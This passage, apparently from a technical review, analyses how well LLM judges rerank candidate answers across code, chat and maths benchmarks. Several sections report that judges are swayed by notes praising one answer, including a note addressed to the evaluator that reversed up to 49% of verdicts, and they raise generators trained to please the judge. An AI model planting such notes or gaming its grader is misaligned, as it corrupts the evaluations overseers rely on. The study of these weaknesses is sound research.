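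The judges also used the text around the code. Jiang and colleagues gave 12 judges three versions of the same responses. Average accuracy was 71.4% with the full response, 70.3% with only the code and its comments, and 69.3% with the comments removed as well. Comments and explanations describe what the code is meant to do, which makes it easier to notice when it does something else. But a judge that relies on them can also believe a wrong comment.

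Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured how much such claims can sway a judge. They left the code in the CodeJudgeBench pairs unchanged and added a short note about the two answers to the prompt. One note called the first answer a refined revision and the second an unrefined draft. The table shows how accurately two small open models judged solutions to programming problems when the correct program came first and when it came second.

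| What the note said of the first answer | Qwen3-4B, correct first | Qwen3-4B, correct second | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct first | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 67.50% | 75.41% | 60.99% | 44.27% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 71.68% | 71.68% | 78.12% | 23.86% |
| Refined revision | 76.72% | 65.49% | 86.93% | 16.79% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 76.38% | 66.85% | 92.56% | 8.44% |
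| Extended and highly detailed | 57.56% | 80.24% | 30.36% | 72.07% |

With the note about tone, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first answer almost every time, whether or not it was correct. Its accuracy over both orders was 50.5% with the note and 52.6% without it, so it was close to chance either way. The note also made Qwen3-4B choose the first answer more often, but its average accuracy stayed at about 71.5%.

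The note described one answer as long and detailed, which counted against it, although judges of ordinary prose often favour length. It described the other answer as concise and to the point, which many programmers would take as praise.

In these tests, the favourable description always stayed with the first position, so running each comparison in both orders would cancel most of its effect. But in reranking, the favourable description may be part of the candidate itself, such as a code comment that it handles every edge case. The comment stays with the candidate in both orders, so the judge may favour it both times.

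Zhao and colleagues also tested a GPT model, which was right 80.0% of the time without a note. The "refined revision" note raised this to 89.2%, and the note about length and detail lowered it to 70.0%. To save money, they ran this model only with the correct program first, so the rise could come from a stronger bias towards the first answer rather than better judgement.

Asking a judge the same question twice is a poor way to detect these biases. The GPT model gave the same verdict in 85.1% of repeated comparisons, and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did so in 58.6%. Adding the note about tone raised Qwen's rate to 86.1% because the model then consistently followed the note.

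Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict on only about 49% of the pairs of solutions. On the rest, it often wrote until it ran out of space or started to solve the problem itself. Its accuracy figures leave out these pairs, but a reranking system would have to handle them.

### Results from 2026

The best judge in CodeJudgeBench dates from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 probably read code better. Newer tests suggest that models about a year old still struggled with small differences. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), judges compare a correct formal proof with a flawed one. When the flawed proof differed only minimally from the correct one, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 46% of pairs, GPT-5.2 on 26% and Skywork-Critic 70B on 22%. Scores far below 50%, the rate expected from guessing, suggest that the benchmark counts some ties or inconsistent verdicts as failures. Formal proofs are stricter than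 ordinary programs, so these figures are better evidence of how well judges spot small changes than of how well they read everyday code.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) compares LLM judges' choices with the preferences of developers, who may care about style as well as correctness. OpenAI's o3-mini, an older reasoning model, agreed with the developers on 57.5% of code completions, 53.2% of requested edits and 66.3% of chat answers. Its scores were 46.6%, 36.6% and 52.0% on a stricter measure that accounts for the order of the answers.

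Other results are more favourable to judges. In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026), selection by small models always beat both a random choice and picking the program the generator gave the highest probability. With ten candidates from a 3B generator, the chosen programs solved 52.1% of the problems, 3.4 points more than a 33B model of the same family. This contradicts JETTS less directly than it may seem to, since the baseline here is a random choice, not the greedy answer.

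*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) uses a judge called ARBITER, which accepts or rejects each program separately, and then picks at random from the programs with the most acceptances. In every setting, eight verdicts per program led to better choices than one. For comparison, the paper cites an earlier system, Agentic Verifier, which raised Qwen3-30B's score on LiveCodeBench from 66.2% with a random choice to 73.6% when choosing among eight candidates. A perfect selector reached 81.1% on a freshly generated set of eight, so the earlier system seems to have closed about half of the gap between random and perfect selection.

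## Open chat questions: scores against comparisons in a best-of-four audit

Open chat has no hidden tests, so researchers can check a judge's choices only against another opinion of the answers. Landesberg did this for 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate answers. Llama-3.3-70B wrote two with the same instructions and a third with different ones, and a 405B Llama model wrote the fourth. The judge, identified in the audit as GPT-5, scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. The highest score won, with ties broken at random.

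A common way to check such a judge is to correlate its scores with reference labels across all answers. The correlation here was 0.47, which many teams would accept, but the judge recovered only 21.0% of the gap between random choice and the oracle (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). It picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random pick.

### Agreement between prompts and within them

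Some questions get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. A judge that notices this will agree with the labels overall, even if it can't tell the answers to any one question apart. Here is an invented example with two prompts and three candidates each:

| Prompt | Candidate | Label | Judge's score | Label minus prompt average | Score minus prompt average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
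| 1 | A | 90 | 80 | +10 | −3.3 |
| 1 | B | 80 | 90 | 0 | +6.7 |
| 1 | C | 70 | 80 | −10 | −3.3 |
| 2 | D | 40 | 50 | +10 | −3.3 |
| 2 | E | 30 | 60 | 0 | +6.7 |
| 2 | F | 20 | 50 | −10 | −3.3 |

Over all six answers, the correlation between labels and scores is 0.91. The judge picks B and E, whose labels average 55, the same as random choice would average. The best answers, A and D, average 65, so the judge gains none of the 10 points available over random choice, and its recovery is zero.

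Landesberg splits each score S into the average for prompt x and the deviation of candidate i from that average:

S(x, i) = μ(x) + ε(x, i)

The labels can be split in the same way. The last two columns of the table show both sets of deviations, and the correlation between them is the within-prompt correlation, which is zero here. Only the deviations affect the choice, because all the candidates for a prompt share the same μ(x). Adding 20 points to every score for prompt 1 would change the overall correlation but not the winner.

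In the audit, differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Within a prompt, the correlation between scores and labels was only 0.27. Recovery equals this correlation in the joint normal model from the AlpacaEval section, so the model would give 27%, not far from the measured 21.0%.

The mix of candidates can also make a judge look better than it is. The data include a fifth answer to each prompt, from a model instructed to confuse and mislead the user. Adding it raises the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge is no better at separating the four serious answers. A test with some obviously bad answers is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge reranks.

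Rescaling the scores does not help either. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) fits a curve that converts a cheap judge's scores into estimates of more expensive labels. The method works well for comparing whole systems, where errors on single answers average out, and it ordered pairs of systems correctly 94% of the time. But a curve that only rises leaves the candidates for a prompt in the same order. When Landesberg applied such curves to five judges, recovery changed by an average of −0.3 points.

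### Why so many answers tie

The judge could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so the choice was nearly always partly random.

Some ties are correct, because a question can have several right answers. *RewardBench 2* includes a set of such questions, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A judge does well on them if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right ones similar scores. In the Chatbot Arena data, though, only 16.1% of pairs were labelled as ties, so the judge tied about four times as often as it should have.

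Having only 20 different scores does little harm by itself. In a simulation by Landesberg, a judge with a fixed amount of noise recovered 57.6% of the gap with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. The harm seems to come from bunching, where many answers get the same score. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) examined 480 answers from a public sample of Landesberg and Narayan's data and found that GPT-4.1-nano had given 61.0% of them exactly 85 out of 100.

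Landesberg also rounded the judge's scores to 20 levels, found no change in recovery, and concluded that coarse scoring was not the full explanation. The test is weak because rounding to 20 levels changes little for a judge that already uses about 20 values. Rounding made no difference on 300 prompts from *RewardBench 2* either. Separate scoring did far better on those prompts, with ties on 19.4% of pairs and a recovery of 86.7%, probably because most of them have one right answer and three wrong ones. The benchmark tests LLM judges both by having them rate each answer alone and by having them pick one of four, but its leaderboard reports only the higher result, so it can't show whether scoring or comparing works better.

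In JETTS, leniency made the ties worse. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often gave many of the ten candidates a 4 or 5 out of 5, and the most lenient judges consistently rated all ten equally high. The result then depends on which of the tied answers is drawn. A judge would look terrible if the draw always picked the worst one, and would come close to the oracle if it always picked the best.

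One remedy is to score each answer several times and take the average. On 500 of the Chatbot Arena prompts, averaging five scores cut ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the newly broken ties evidently did not lead to better choices. Rescoring just the top two answers, and only when they were close, reached 51.0% with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

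### Comparisons win on 7,000 pairs

A judge that compares two answers directly can't avoid choosing between them by giving both a score of 85. Landesberg tested direct comparison on 7,000 pairs, with a prompt that allowed a tie only if the answers were truly indistinguishable. The judge chose between two answers in this test, rather than among four as in the audit.

| Method | Tied pairs | Correct when not tied | Recovery |
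|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

The scores tied on 3,662 pairs whose labels differed. Direct comparison produced a winner for 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Over the whole test, its accuracy was 66.3% on pairs with similar labels and 94.1% on pairs with labels far apart. Including 500 pairs with an answer from the deliberately unhelpful model inflates the recovery figures, but both methods were tested on the same pairs.

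Landesberg then used these comparisons to choose among four candidates on 3,741 prompts. Recovery was 51.3%, compared with 20.7% with separate scores. This is only a rough test of a tournament, because the 7,000 pairs cover fewer than two of the six possible pairs per prompt on average.

### Scores win in the full round-robin

An appendix to the audit reports a stricter test, in which each judge compared all six pairs of answers for each prompt and Landesberg counted the tokens. Scoring did better than pairwise comparison with both judges.

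| Judge and method | Prompts | Calls per prompt | Recovery | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, separate scores | 100 | 4 | 26.2% | 199,087 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, round-robin | 100 | 6 | 12.3% | 478,549 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, four of the six comparisons | 100 | 4 | 14.5% | About 319,000 |
| GPT-5, separate scores | 40 | 4 | 79.8% | 180,389 |
| GPT-5, round-robin | 40 | 6 | 68.6% | 370,950 |
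| GPT-5, four of the six comparisons | 40 | 4 | 73.2% | About 247,000 |

The two approximate totals are two thirds of the round-robin's. The version with four comparisons seems to match scoring only in the number of calls, although the audit describes it as matching in tokens. Comparison prompts are longer, so four comparisons use about 60% more tokens than four scores with GPT-4.1-mini and 37% more with GPT-5. The tokens used for four scores would cover two or three comparisons per prompt. Per token, scoring gained about five times as much as the round-robin with GPT-4.1-mini and 2.4 times as much with GPT-5.

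These samples are small. With 5,000 prompts, the main test's confidence interval was about 2.2 points either way. If the uncertainty grows in the usual way as the sample shrinks, the interval is about 16 points either way with 100 prompts and 25 with 40. GPT-4.1-mini's separate scores recovered 43.6% in another test with 500 prompts and only 26.2% here, which gives some idea of the noise. The partial version also beat the full round-robin with both judges, and it is hard to see how dropping a third of the comparisons would help except by luck.

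So the test is weak evidence that comparing is worse than scoring, but stronger evidence against a 40-point advantage for comparing, which would probably have shown up even in samples this small.

### Whose opinion the labels are

Landesberg explains the reversal by saying comparisons help only when they are accurate enough for the task and budget. This doesn't account for the size of the change in GPT-5's results, which was mostly in its separate scores. Those recovered 21.1% of the gap in the first test and 79.8% in the second. Its comparisons recovered 61.2% and then 68.6%, which is fairly steady given that the tasks differed.

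The origin of the labels suggests an explanation. The audit reuses labels from an earlier dataset, apparently the one Landesberg and Narayan describe, which has Chatbot Arena prompts and the same five sources of answers. In that dataset, GPT-5 produced the reference labels by rating each answer from 0 to 100, and the cheap judge, GPT-4.1-nano, used the same rating prompt. No person rated the answers, although one remark in the audit implies that people produced its main labels.

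If the main judge in the audit really was GPT-5, then GPT-5 produced both the scores and the labels, and a correlation of 0.47 between them is strangely low. The scores look more like GPT-4.1-nano's. In a separate test against labels from GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1-nano had an overall correlation of 0.49 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, almost the same as the main test's 0.47 and 0.27 (though GPT-4.1-nano's recovery was only 2%). The audit also lists GPT-5's temperature as 0, but Landesberg and Narayan report that this setting was unavailable for the same version of the model.

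The main test therefore probably used the stored GPT-4.1-nano scores. This is an inference from the published figures, but Landesberg names GPT-5 throughout. If the inference is right, the test on 7,000 pairs compared a weak model's scores with a strong model's pairwise judgments, and much of the jump from 21.1% to 61.2% came from changing the judge. The round-robin test, though small, would then be the fairer comparison of the two methods.

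Even the round-robin test was probably biased towards scoring, because GPT-5 nearly repeated the procedure that had produced the labels when it scored the answers one at a time. With six calls for six pairs, the judge also saw each pair in only one order, so position bias could affect the result.

AlpacaEval's grader, by contrast, gives comparison an advantage because it compares two replies, as a pairwise judge does. This may partly explain why comparison beat single ratings by so much there. It can't be the whole explanation, since Zhou and colleagues found that comparison also did better on their mathematics sets, where the grader checks a final answer. The five-point scale probably also weakened their single ratings.

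### Which judges the labels favour

Landesberg also had five models score the four candidates separately on a shared set of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
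| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2 is a later version of GPT-5, which apparently wrote the labels, so some of its lead may come from preferring the same answers. It also tied far less often than the other judges, which would help with any labels. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. Llama-3.3-70B was also in an odd position, because it had written three of the four answers it was scoring.

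Selection was also weak on 512 mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, so the chat labels are not the only cause. Landesberg found a within-prompt correlation of 0.30 and a recovery of 30% on these problems. Only 30% of the variance in the mathematics labels lay between prompts, so the overall correlation of 0.38 was less misleading than it was for chat.

Landesberg also tested ordinary reranking, with one generator, on 24 prompts. Llama-3.3-70B wrote four answers to each prompt, GPT-4.1-mini scored them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the labels. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was 2.2%. With so few prompts, the recovery figure could easily be off by 30 percentage points, so it does not show that scoring is useless with a single generator. A larger version of this pilot would be more informative than any of the tests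 above.

### When comparing makes a bias worse

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, argue that showing a judge two answers together can strengthen its biases. They tested judges on two sets of pairs that people had labelled. MT-Bench supplied 1,131 human judgements on ordinary chatbot answers. The adversarial part of LLMBar supplied 319 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks more impressive but does not. The table shows how often four of the judges agreed with the human labels:

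| Judge | MT-Bench, rated separately | MT-Bench, compared | LLMBar, rated separately | LLMBar, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.55% | 60.65% | 52.35% | 36.05% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.72% | 67.20% | 78.05% | 68.03% |
| GPT-4 | 54.64% | 67.90% | 82.76% | 77.74% |
| GPT-4o | 52.29% | 69.41% | 87.77% | 85.89% |

Pairwise comparison worked better than scoring on the ordinary answers but worse on the deceptive ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 36% accuracy is the clearest sign of bias, because random errors would only pull it towards 50%. For the other judges, extra noise could explain the drop equally well. The drop shrinks from 16.3 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1.9 with GPT-4o, so it may be small or absent with the much stronger judges of late 2026.

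Jeong and colleagues also computed the ratings differently on the two sets. On LLMBar, they averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability that the judge gave it, which breaks almost all ties. On MT-Bench, they used the judge's plain rating. Some of the advantage of pairwise comparison on MT-Bench may therefore come from ties in the ratings, which were also a problem in the Chatbot Arena audit.

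The judges often noticed the fault and chose the faulty answer anyway. The researchers read 100 explanations that had ended in a wrong verdict, and 64 of them correctly described the weaknesses of the worse answer. This led them to a method called PREPAIR, in which the judge first analyses each answer alone, then reads both analyses and compares the answers.

With GPT-4o-mini, PREPAIR raised accuracy on LLMBar from 68.03% to 78.06%, the same level as separate rating. On MT-Bench it lowered accuracy from 67.20% to 64.10%, which was still better than separate rating. With GPT-4o, accuracy changed by less than half a point on either set. The method needs one extra call per candidate to analyze it, and the judge can reuse that analysis in every comparison, so a round-robin of ten candidates in both orders would take 100 calls instead of 90.

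## Stronger judges: size, reasoning and the FARE evaluators

A judge is most useful when it is much smaller than the generator. If the judge is larger, the user may do better by asking the large model for the answer. On MATH, SFR-Judge 70B raised Llama-3.1 8B's score from 24.70% to 36.71%, using 90 judge calls per problem. Llama-3.1 70B, the model Salesforce built this judge from, scores 43.81% with a single greedy answer.

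### Small judges and large generators

For each type of task, Zhou and colleagues fitted a line relating normalised helpfulness, h, to the ratio of the judge's parameter count to the generator's. In mathematics, h rose significantly with the ratio. It was negative on average at a ratio of about 0.1, roughly that of an 8B judge choosing among a 70B model's answers. On instruction following, h was positive at every ratio and rose only slightly. On code, h was negative at every ratio, and the ratio made no difference.

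Zhou and colleagues take the mathematics result as a sign that small judges can't guide large generators. That seems too broad, because the average mixes good judges with bad ones. On MATH, the answers SFR-Judge 8B chose beat the greedy answer for all four general models. The table also includes the two newer FARE judges, discussed below.

| Generator | Greedy | SFR-Judge 8B | SFR-Judge 70B | FARE-8B | FARE-20B | Oracle |
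|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 24.70% | 29.98% | 36.71% | 35.73% | 50.83% | 53.47% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 43.81% | 48.11% | 51.81% | 53.47% | 65.41% | 68.35% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 57.10% | 59.06% | 64.05% | 65.03% | 74.32% | 78.17% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 62.99% | 65.86% | 68.20% | 70.17% | 79.98% | 82.78% |

SFR-Judge 8B has an h of 0.18 with both Llama 8B and Llama 70B, even though the second generator is almost nine times larger. FARE-8B's h stays between 0.36 and 0.39 across all four generators. The answers picked by two weaker small judges, Prometheus-2 7B and OffsetBias 8B, were worse than Llama 70B's greedy answer. At least on MATH, the quality of the judge seems to matter more than its size relative to the generator.

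### Why RewardBench hides the difference

Small judges do about as well as large ones on RewardBench but not on JETTS, as the two Skywork-Critic models showed. This is probably because RewardBench's pairs come from different models and differ more in style. The two kinds of test can even rank judges in opposite orders. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced RRM-7B and RRM-32B, judges that reason at length before naming a winner, and tested them on RewardBench and on choosing one answer from 32.

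| Selector | RewardBench, all | RewardBench, reasoning | MATH, best of 32 | GPQA, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 94.3% | 98.1% | 56.3% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 88.1% | 56.9% | 46.3% |
| RRM-7B | 82.2% | 90.0% | 82.0% | 49.2% |
| RRM-32B | 91.2% | 98.3% | 89.8% | 61.1% |

RRM-7B trails the Skywork reward model by 12 points on RewardBench, and by 8 on the benchmark's reasoning questions, but leads by almost 26 points when choosing among MATH solutions. Different training data probably doesn't explain the reversal, since about five in seven of RRM-7B's training pairs came from Skywork's own collection. The comparison with GPT-4o is less fair, because GPT-4o had to pick from all 32 answers at once, while the RRM judges compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament.

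### How Salesforce trained FARE

*Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, published by Salesforce AI Research in October 2025, presents two judges, FARE-8B and FARE-20B. Four of the paper's six authors had also worked on JETTS. The judges were trained on 2.5 million examples, far more than most judges. A third of the examples are pairwise comparisons. In the rest, the judge rates an answer, checks whether it is correct or finds the faulty step in a solution.

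About 1.4 million examples came from existing datasets. The researchers made many of the others by sampling up to 20 answers per question from a pool of twelve models, grading them against known answers and pairing correct answers with wrong ones. They also inserted errors into correct software commands.

They then trained the judges by rejection sampling, in rounds:

1. The judge produces four verdicts on each example, with explanations.
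2. The researchers keep one correct verdict at random, and discard the example if all four are wrong.
3. They fine-tune the judge on the verdicts they kept, starting with the examples it found easiest.
4. The updated judge moves on to a new batch.

The researchers deleted the explanation from 40% of the kept examples for FARE-8B and 60% for FARE-20B, so the judges also learned to give a verdict without one. Skipping the explanation greatly reduces the compute needed for a round-robin, because each of its 90 calls outputs only a few tokens.

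FARE-8B started from Qwen3-8B-Base, and FARE-20B from gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI that uses only 3.6B of its parameters per token. Such judges make the size ratio harder to interpret, since FARE-20B needs less computation per token than many 8B models.

### FARE on JETTS

The table gives h for each dataset, averaged over the two Llama and two Qwen generators. The last two columns use a prompt that asks for an explanation.

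| Dataset | FARE-8B | FARE-20B | FARE-20B, explained | gpt-oss-20B, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| GSM8K | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| CHAMP | −0.07 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| HumanEval+ | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| MBPP+ | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

FARE-20B was the only judge in the paper to beat the greedy answer with every generator on every dataset tested. Some of these gains were tiny, such as with Qwen-2.5 72B on GSM8K, where the answers it chose were correct on one more problem out of 1,319.

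The tests also cover only 24 of the 44 combinations in JETTS. They leave out AlpacaEval, IFEval and all four specialised generators, including Qwen-2.5-Math and Qwen-2.5-Coder, whose greedy answers were hard to beat. FARE-20B still clearly improves on the 2024 judges, especially for code, but the tests don't show that it helps everywhere.

The near-perfect MATH scores may be partly due to training on similar questions. Some of the training questions came from MATH, although the researchers removed examples whose text overlapped with test questions. FARE-20B's h is 0.34 on CHAMP, another set of competition problems, which is not among the listed training sources. Whether the judge was trained on a generator's answers seems to matter less. On MATH, h is slightly higher with Qwen-2.5 72B (0.86), which was not among the twelve models in the pool, than with Qwen-2.5 32B (0.82), which was.

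FARE-8B did worse than the greedy answer in five of the 24 combinations, always with a generator of 32B or more:

| Dataset and generator | Greedy | FARE-8B | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAMP, Qwen-2.5 32B | 75.19% | 70.00% | 14 of 270 |
| CHAMP, Qwen-2.5 72B | 71.48% | 70.00% | 4 of 270 |
| MBPP+, Llama-3.1 70B | 65.08% | 62.17% | 11 of 378 |
| MBPP+, Qwen-2.5 72B | 76.19% | 75.40% | 3 of 378 |
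| BigCodeBench, Llama-3.1 70B | 45.44% | 43.86% | 18 of 1,140 |

The losses of three and four problems could easily be due to chance. On HumanEval+, by contrast, FARE-8B's h rises from 0.04 with Llama 8B to 0.37 with Qwen 72B. A small judge can therefore help a large generator, but FARE-8B does so reliably only on MATH, GSM8K and HumanEval+.

FARE-20B and gpt-oss-20B have the same architecture and size, so comparing them shows what the extra training added. When both judges chose among Llama 8B's answers on MATH with the same prompt, FARE-20B scored 49.85% (660 problems) and gpt-oss-20B scored 29.83% (395 problems), while the oracle got 708 problems right. (The paper's text gives 29.93% for gpt-oss-20B, but only 29.83% corresponds to a whole number of problems.) On BigCodeBench, FARE-20B's lead is only 0.7 to 1.9 points.

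The researchers ran gpt-oss-20B at its lowest reasoning setting, so longer reasoning might close part of the gap on MATH. That gap was again hard to predict from pairwise accuracy. On PPE Correctness, which uses fixed pairs, FARE-20B scored 74.4% and gpt-oss-20B 71.7%.

### Judges trained to reason or to run code

FARE learned from its own correct verdicts. Other recent judges are trained with reinforcement learning, in which the judge generates different lines of reasoning and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The RRM judges receive a reward of +1 for choosing the correct response and −1 otherwise, so nobody has to write examples of good reasoning.

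On MATH, with eight candidates from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, RRM-7B reached 88.7% and RRM-32B 90.4%, compared with 86.8% for majority vote and 91.7% for the oracle. A 72B process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution, reached 88.5%. The RRM scores come from knockouts that repeated every comparison eight times; with one comparison per match, they were 88.2% and 90.0%.

Reasoning in words is less useful when the judge has to count or execute something. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 4B and 8B judges, called TIR-Judge, to write and run Python before giving a verdict. They tested these judges and RRM-7B on IFEval candidates from JETTS, using knockouts. The table gives the number of prompts passed out of 541. The greedy, SFR-Judge and oracle figures are from JETTS.

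| Generator | Greedy | RRM-7B | SFR-Judge 70B | TIR-Judge 4B | TIR-Judge 8B | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 434 | 436 | 447 | 465 | 465 | 487 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 452 | 454 | 460 | 478 | 476 | 498 |

The 4B judge captured more than half of the possible gain, at least twice as much as SFR-Judge 70B, while RRM-7B scored almost the same as the greedy answer. Part of the 4B judge's success may be specific to the benchmark, because TIR-Judge's training data included constraints that a program can check, much like IFEval's.

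Access to a Python interpreter did not help by itself. On Peng and colleagues' pairs of constrained responses, untrained Qwen3-8B was right 61.3% of the time without code and 52.5% with it. The 8B judges that Xu and colleagues trained from this model reached 68.9% and 74.3%. Judges trained without code execution did worse on reasoning and constraints but slightly better on chat and safety.

Their BigCodeBench results are harder to use. A single unselected answer from the 32B Qwen generator solves 459 problems in their table, but in JETTS a random choice solves 509 and the greedy answer 519, so the grading may have differed. Within their table, TIR-Judge 8B picked 541 correct programs and RRM-7B picked 515, so running code did help. The gain over greedy decoding is uncertain.

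### Fast substitutes for a judge

Long reasoning makes pairwise selection slow. The decision models of 2026, which write no text, are much faster. The survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) puts a typical decision at 10 to 70 milliseconds for a decision model and 0.5 to 5 seconds for an ordinary language model, which can also cost 40 to 400 times as much. At those speeds, 90 comparisons run in sequence would take about 1 to 6 seconds with a decision model and 45 seconds to 7.5 minutes with a language model.

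Subramanian found that the best decision models are about as accurate as a frontier model used without reasoning. On 350 JudgeBench pairs, where GPT-4o wrote both answers, d1-ultra was right 84.6% of the time and GPT-5.6 without reasoning 84.4%. With reasoning, GPT-5.6 reached 93.1%.

The difference is larger when judges select a response. Subramanian had judges choose among 16 responses to each of 180 questions with a single correct answer. The best decision model, DReX-Max, picked a correct response 79.3% of the time using a checklist, compared with 91.2% for GPT-5.6 and 94.6% for Claude Opus 5.5, both with reasoning.

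The decision models caught up when GPT-5.6 first wrote a short reference answer and they only had to check whether each response agreed with it. Jev 1.14 then scored 90.8%, at $0.0051 per prompt compared with $0.0827 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. But a user who already has GPT-5.6's answer could just return it. The method makes more sense when the candidates are needed, for example to train the generator. It also works poorly when a question has many good answers. On *RewardBench 2*, adding a reference lowered Jev's accuracy from 81.7% to 75.4%.

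A user can also send only the uncertain cases to a stronger judge. On LLMBar, a system that passed 17% of pairs from a decision model to Opus 5.5 matched Opus alone at 91.7%. On the harder JudgeBench pairs, the system passed on 60% and still scored about two points below Opus alone. Reranking produces many close pairs, so its savings would probably be closer to those on JudgeBench.

Some decision models are easy to manipulate. Subramanian tested 14 models by adding a note addressed to the evaluator to the wrong response. The note reversed between 16.7% and 49.0% of correct verdicts for nine of the models and at most 4.7% for the other five. This matters most if the generator has been trained to please the judge.

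### Separating size, reasoning and training

The RRM researchers made the cleanest comparison of size with reasoning. They trained a second pair of judges, called DirectJudge, from the same base models and on the same data, but to give a verdict without reasoning. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Category | 7B, no reasoning | 7B, reasoning | 32B, no reasoning | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
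| Chat | 86.0% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| Difficult chat | 69.7% | 70.4% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Safety | 85.5% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Reasoning | 79.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 98.3% |

On reasoning questions, letting the 7B judge reason helped almost as much as replacing it with a 32B judge. On chat, the larger model was much better, and reasoning made little difference or made the results worse. However, the researchers did not use DirectJudge to choose among many candidates, and RewardBench is a poor guide to how well a judge does that.

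Subramanian partly fills this gap by comparing the same model with and without reasoning. On the 16-response task, reasoning raised GPT-5.6's score from 74.4% to 91.2%. On JudgeBench, it raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 65.6% to 84.0%, about the level of GPT-5.6 without reasoning. But with reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B typically took 117 seconds per judgement on a laptop.

FARE-20B doesn't fit this pattern neatly, since it reached its MATH scores by giving verdicts without explanations. Across the 24 JETTS combinations, it did better without explanations in 12, worse in eight and the same in four. But when it had to find the faulty step in a mathematical solution, leaving out explanations lowered its score from 84.4 to 73.3. Enough training on right and wrong answers may teach a judge to recognise errors in familiar kinds of problem without working through them, but the published ablations don't test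 this directly.

These results also don't settle which training method is better. Xu and colleagues got modest gains from rejection sampling and much larger ones from reinforcement learning, but they had about 26,000 examples. FARE used only rejection sampling, with nearly 100 times as many examples.

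## Competitive programming: a model comparing its own solutions

FARE and the other trained judges are separate models from the generator. In *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), a single model writes several programs and then judges them by reading them in pairs. The paper tests this method mainly on competitive programming, where a program must pass hidden tests within a time limit.

### How V1 chooses the pairs

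In each comparison, the model reads two programs and rates both from 1 to 10. The higher rating wins, and equal ratings are a tie. The gap between the ratings r sets the weight of the verdict:

w(i, j) = max(|r(i) − r(j)| / 9, 0.1)

A 9–3 verdict has a weight of 0.67 and a 6–5 verdict a weight of 0.11. The minimum of 0.1 matters only for ties, since any two different whole-number ratings give at least 0.11. A program's score is its weighted win rate:

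μ(i) = Σ w(i, j) v(i, j) / Σ w(i, j)

Here v is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and the sums run over all the comparisons that program i has been in.

The algorithm spends its budget of comparisons in two phases:

1. **Coverage.** Every program meets at least two different opponents. The first pairs are random. After that, each program meets the new opponent with the closest score.
2. **Refinement.** The algorithm ranks the programs by score and works down the list, pairing each one with the closest-scoring free program in the next eight places. It then updates the scores and repeats until the budget runs out.

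The refinement phase is a form of Swiss pairing. It concentrates on solutions with close scores because the results of those comparisons are the least predictable and so add the most information.

Here is an invented run with six programs and 12 comparisons:

| Round | Ratings | Scores afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage 1 | A 9–5 D, B 7–6 E, C 8–2 F | A, B and C 1.00; D, E and F 0 |
| Coverage 2 | A 7–6 B, C 8–4 D, E 6–3 F | A and C 1.00; E 0.75; B 0.50; D and F 0 |
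| Refinement 1 | C 9–5 A, B 8–5 E, D 5–4 F | C 1.00; B 0.80; A 0.56; E 0.43; D 0.11; F 0 |
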